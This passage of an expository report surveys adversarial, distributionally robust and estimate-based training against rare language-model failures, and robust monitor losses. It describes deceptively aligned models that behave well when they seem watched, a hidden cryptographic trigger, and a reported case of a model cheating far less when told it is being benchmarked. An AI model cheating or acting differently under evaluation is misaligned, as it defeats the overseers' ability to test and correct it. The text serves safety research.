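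Forecastability training makes it less important for the evaluation set to contain every risky kind of input, but only if the missing kinds appear in the training data. Most of the small evaluation sets contained no optimized attacks, but the training data did, so the model could learn to bring the attacks' scores closer to the line. Schwarzer and Niekum tested only kinds of input that they had also trained on. If one prompt in a hundred million triggers a failure unlike anything in the training data, neither the loss nor the forecast will reflect it.

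## Training against the worst inputs or the worst distribution

When a failure is too rare to appear in a sample of ordinary prompts, a developer can search for prompts that cause it and train the model on those. The training objective then becomes, in effect, the maximum loss over prompts instead of the average. A developer who could find that maximum would get a guarantee for every prompt in the set searched. In practice, the search misses some prompts that cause failures, and some failures may have triggers that no search could find.

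### Two min-max problems

Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the mean harm score of the answers that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to prompt $x$. Ordinary training minimizes the average of $h_\theta$ over prompts. Adversarial training instead aims at

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{x\in S}\ h_\theta(x),$$

where $S$ is the set of prompts that the developer wants to protect against. Developers approximate this with a loop:

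1. Search $S$ for prompts that lead the current model to give harmful answers.
2. Train the model to handle those prompts well.
3. Search again, because the updated model may have different weaknesses.

Distributionally robust training takes the maximum over a set $\mathcal U$ of prompt distributions:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{P\in\mathcal U}\ E_{x\sim P}[h_\theta(x)].$$

The set of distributions might contain one for each language or group of users, or every distribution within some distance of the training data. In *Property Elicitation on Imprecise Probabilities*, Bailie and Derr (2025) justify using such a set by pointing out that nobody knows during training exactly which distribution the model will face in deployment.

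Suppose a developer solves each problem exactly and the minimum is 0.001 in both cases. With adversarial training, mean harm is at most 0.001 on every prompt in $S$, so it is at most 0.001 for any mix of those prompts, however different from the training data. With distributionally robust training, the bound holds for every distribution in $\mathcal U$ and every mixture of them, but mean harm on a single prompt can be much higher. For example, a prompt that makes up a thousandth of each distribution could lead to harm 1 every time. Neither guarantee bounds the harm of the worst output, because $h_\theta$ is an average over outputs.

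Expected shortfall is a special case of the second problem. Let $\mathcal U$ be the set of distributions that make no prompt more than 100 times as common as in the training data. The worst of these puts all its weight on the worst 1% of prompts, so the objective is the expected shortfall of $h_\theta$ across prompts at the 99% level.

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) combines the two approaches in a method called WARDEN. It first finds attacks by perturbing the vectors that represent a prompt inside the model. Earlier methods averaged the losses on these attacks uniformly, which can give too little weight to rare attacks with a high loss. WARDEN instead minimizes the worst expected loss over distributions close to the observed one. When KL divergence measures closeness, the worst distribution multiplies the weight of an attack with loss $\ell$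 by $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ depends on how far the distribution may move. Suppose one attack in a batch of 100 has a loss of 5 and the others have a loss of 0.1. A uniform average gives that attack 1% of the weight, while the exponential formula with $\lambda=1$ gives it 58%, though reweighting can't help with attacks that the search didn't find.

### What a robustly trained monitor reports

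A monitor trained with squared loss on the worst group of prompts generally doesn't report the worst group's harm.

Suppose a monitor has to report one number $r$ for two groups of prompts that it can't tell apart. One group always leads to harm 0 and the other to harm 1. The squared errors are $r^2$ and $(1-r)^2$, and the larger of the two is lowest at $r=0.5$, where both are 0.25. A monitor trained to minimize the larger error therefore reports 0.5, which is wrong for both groups. Reporting 1 would be right for the harmful group, but the error on the harmless group would be 1.

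The best report can even match the safer group's harm rate. Suppose answers are either harmful or harmless, and the two groups have harm rates of 60% and 90%. For a reported harm rate $r$, the expected squared loss on a group with harm rate $p$ is $r^2+p(1-2r)$. When $r$ is above 0.5, this loss is higher for the group with the lower harm rate. The 60% group therefore determines the worst loss, and the best report is 0.6.

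Bailie and Derr's general result explains both examples. Under some technical conditions, robust training elicits the feature's value at the distribution with the highest Bayes risk, which is the hardest one to predict but not necessarily the most harmful. For squared loss, the Bayes risk is the variance, so the monitor reports the mean of the distribution with the largest variance. That distribution can be a mixture, and in the first example it is the even mixture of the two groups.

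A small change to the loss fixes this for harm scores between 0 and 1. Add $2y-y^2$ to the squared loss, which gives

$$L(r,y)=r^2+2y(1-r).$$

The loss still elicits the mean in ordinary training, but the extra term changes which group is worst in robust training. A group with mean $\mu$ has expected loss $r^2+2\mu(1-r)$, which increases with $\mu$ for every report below 1. The most harmful group therefore has the highest loss, and the best report is that group's mean, which is 1 in the first example and 0.9 in the second. Bailie and Derr leave open how, in general, losses that elicit the same feature in ordinary training differ in robust training, but they give one loss that elicits the highest value of the exponential feature $\frac1\gamma\ln E[e^{\gamma Y}]$ in the set.

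If the monitor can tell the groups apart, none of this is necessary, because it can learn each group's mean with ordinary squared loss and the developer can take the larger mean.

Training a policy also avoids the problem, because the objective is the harm itself rather than the error in a report. Suppose a model's mean harm is 0 on a group containing 99% of prompts and 1 on a group containing the other 1%. Some change to the model would raise the larger group's mean harm to 0.05 and lower the smaller group's to 0.1. Robust training would make this change because it lowers the worst group's mean harm from 1 to 0.1, but ordinary training wouldn't, because it raises average harm from 0.01 to about 0.05. Whether protecting the smaller group is worth a fivefold increase in average harm depends on who is in that group and what the harms are.

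### Which features are elicitable over a set of distributions

Bailie and Derr extend the definition of elicitability by replacing the expected loss with the worst expected loss over a set $\mathcal P$ of distributions. A loss elicits a feature $f$ of such sets if

$$f(\mathcal P)=\arg\min_r\ \sup_{P\in\mathcal P}E_{Y\sim P}[L(r,Y)]$$

for every set in a stated collection. Provided the collection contains the mixtures and unions involved, they prove that an elicitable feature must meet four conditions:

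- Adding mixtures of distributions already in the set doesn't change the feature's value.
- If two sets share a value, so does the set we get by mixing each distribution in one with each distribution in the other, always in the same proportion.
- If two sets share a value, so does their union.
- For sets that contain only one distribution, the feature is elicitable in the ordinary sense.

The last condition means that robust training can't elicit any feature that ordinary training can't. The variance, the expected shortfall alone and the worst case over outputs all fail it. The union condition excludes other features, including the gap between the highest and lowest group means. A set containing only the harmless group or only the harmful group has a gap of 0, but the union of those two sets has a gap of 1. The highest group mean meets all four conditions, and the modified squared loss elicits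 it for scores between 0 and 1. Bailie and Derr don't know whether the four conditions are sufficient in general.

### When the search misses the worst prompt

The guarantee of adversarial training depends on solving the inner maximization. If a search finds a prompt with mean harm 0.2, the maximum is at least 0.2, but failing to find a harmful prompt puts no upper limit on it. So in practice, developers minimize a lower bound on the maximum they want to control.

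*Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) describes two reasons why adversarial training is harder for language models than for classifiers. First, the set of possible prompts is vast and varied. One response, Distributional Adversarial Training, samples new harmful requests and then searches for small variations on each. Second, a model writes its answer one token at a time. Adversarial training can produce a model that looks perfectly safe because it opens with a refusal in every test, but that hasn't learned to recover once it has started an unsafe answer. Sampling will occasionally produce a different opening, and the model may then continue with an unsafe answer.

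*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) recommends concentrating on prompts with a high probability of triggering harmful outputs, on the grounds that very unlikely triggers reveal less about real-world attacks. This is good advice for lowering average harm on a limited budget, but following it means giving up a guarantee for every prompt.

Adversarial training has made models harder to attack, but the remaining failures are not hard to find. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. It adds that red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures before release, regularly misses them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that attackers keep developing new attacks that work on the most advanced models.

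### Training on an estimated probability of catastrophe

The Alignment Research Center's 2024 paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that a better search for bad inputs may never be enough. Its example is an AI engineering assistant that must never suggest an action causing large-scale harm. The center assumes developers have a "catastrophe detector" that flags such actions, and lists three ways a failure could survive adversarial training. Users might try prompts the developer never considered. Attackers might search with more resources than the developer had. The model might also be "deceptively aligned", meaning it has harmful aims but behaves well when it appears to be in training.

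Even if a deceptively aligned model can't tell training from deployment, it can act catastrophically at random. If it does so rarely enough, it will probably get through training without a catastrophe and still cause some in a much longer deployment.

The center's proposal is to stop requiring a concrete bad prompt. The red team instead describes a distribution $D$ of prompts on which catastrophe has some chance, however small, and the developer trains the model to lower an estimate of that chance:

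$$\min_\theta\ \max_{D}\ \hat P_{x\sim D}\big[\text{the detector flags the model's answer to }x\big].$$

This is a form of "relaxed" adversarial training, because describing a suitable distribution should be easier than finding a prompt. The estimate has to come from the model's internal structure. Sampling $D$ instead would change little, because the samples would rarely contain a catastrophe.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose the detector flags an answer only if three conditions all hold, and analysis of the model shows that they are independent. If each holds on one in a million prompts, the probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$. A developer could estimate the three rates with about three million samples, but would need about $10^{18}$ samples to observe a catastrophe directly.

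The 2024 paper also describes a version that uses no samples. This version approximates the network's activations with a normal distribution and computes how each layer changes the distribution's mean and covariance, up to the detector's output. The red team adjusts the input distribution to raise the resulting estimate, and the developer adjusts the model to lower it.

### Objections to the proposal

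The center raises most of the objections itself, starting with the fact that nobody knows how to build a good enough detector. The default plan is to give a weaker, trusted model more time and extra tools to examine each action. If the detector catches a type of catastrophe only rarely, the estimate will be too low but may still separate a dangerous model from a safe one. If it never catches that type, and the stronger model can tell, the estimate won't help. A detector that flags harmless actions too often would also hide the difference between dangerous and safe models.

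The estimates depend on independence assumptions, which can be very wrong. If the three conditions in the example always occurred together, the probability would be one in a million instead of $10^{-18}$. Modeling a network one layer at a time is prone to such mistakes. Suppose one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the prompt, and the next layer computes it again and checks that the answers match. The answers always match, but a layer-by-layer method may treat them as independent coin flips and estimate that they match half the time. Training against a flawed estimate could also lower the estimate without lowering the risk.

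The loss used to build the estimate causes a related difficulty. One of the center's methods learns an approximate description of each layer by minimizing a KL divergence, which is an expected value and so favors descriptions of typical behavior. A feature of the network that matters only in catastrophes would barely change the divergence, just as a tiny share of catastrophic outputs barely changes log loss. The center lists finding a loss more sensitive to such features as a major open question.

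Complexity theory also limits this approach. Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary function is at least NP-hard, so an efficient method that works for every network is unlikely to exist. The center replies that it only needs estimates good enough to notice when a model might cause a catastrophe on purpose. It hopes that a process running alongside training, with a similar amount of compute, could keep track of the structure that training builds. This would roughly double the compute needed, which would be worthwhile if it worked, but there is not yet a method for realistic networks.

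The hardest case may be a model that waits for a specific signal, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet. A red team that can't produce the solution can't build a distribution that gives it more than a negligible probability, so even a perfect estimate for any distribution the team can build would be close to zero.

### Progress by 2026

In the first experiments, Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling beat the methods that extrapolate from a model's internal activations. In 2025, the center made outperforming random sampling its main goal.

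Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* tests the method of estimating a random network's average output from its weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units each, the best methods beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and some needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same accuracy. They did especially well on rare events. Sampling can't measure probabilities much below $1/N$ with $N$ samples, but the new method sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than that to within 30%, with similar computation. It often takes longer to run than sampling, because the center hasn't optimized the code.

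The researchers also trained a network by minimizing an estimated loss, without running it on any inputs. It learned to imitate another network, but no better than with ordinary training. This shows that such training is possible, but not yet that it prevents rare failures.

The Alignment Research Center's methods are still very far from working on useful models. The center says that handling trained networks is essential for practical use. Its *AlgZoo* presents a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. For most of the larger ones, including one with 432 parameters, the center would consider just matching the accuracy of sampling a major breakthrough. In *returning to arc*, the center's returning executive director calls the agenda "an ambitious bet".

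### Prompts outside the training distribution

All the methods in this section, including the relaxed version, train features of whatever distributions the developer supplies. How closely these features match those in deployment depends on how much the deployment prompts differ from the training prompts. If harm scores are never negative and no prompt is more than $k$ times as common in deployment as in training, mean harm in deployment is at most $k$ times mean harm in training. For example, a trigger that always causes harm and makes up one in a billion training prompts adds $10^{-9}$ to the harm rate. If someone publishes the trigger and it then makes up one in a thousand deployment prompts, it adds $10^{-3}$, a million times as much.

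If the trigger has probability zero in training, no finite $k$ works, because two models that differ only in their response to the trigger have the same expected training loss, whichever loss function the developer chooses. Training may still happen to produce the safer model, because networks generalize from the prompts they see. But the *International AI Safety Report* warns that even a perfect training signal can fail to generalize to every new context.

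Recognizable tests create the same kind of gap, because the signs of a test are part of the prompt. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, tested for a difference in behavior. In an environment designed to tempt models to cheat, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts. When the prompt also said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, the rate fell to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a single artificial environment, and peralice calls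 the work very tentative. If the effect is real, a developer who trained Fable 5.2 only on prompts with that sentence would find few examples of cheating to correct, although the model cheats about five times as often without it.
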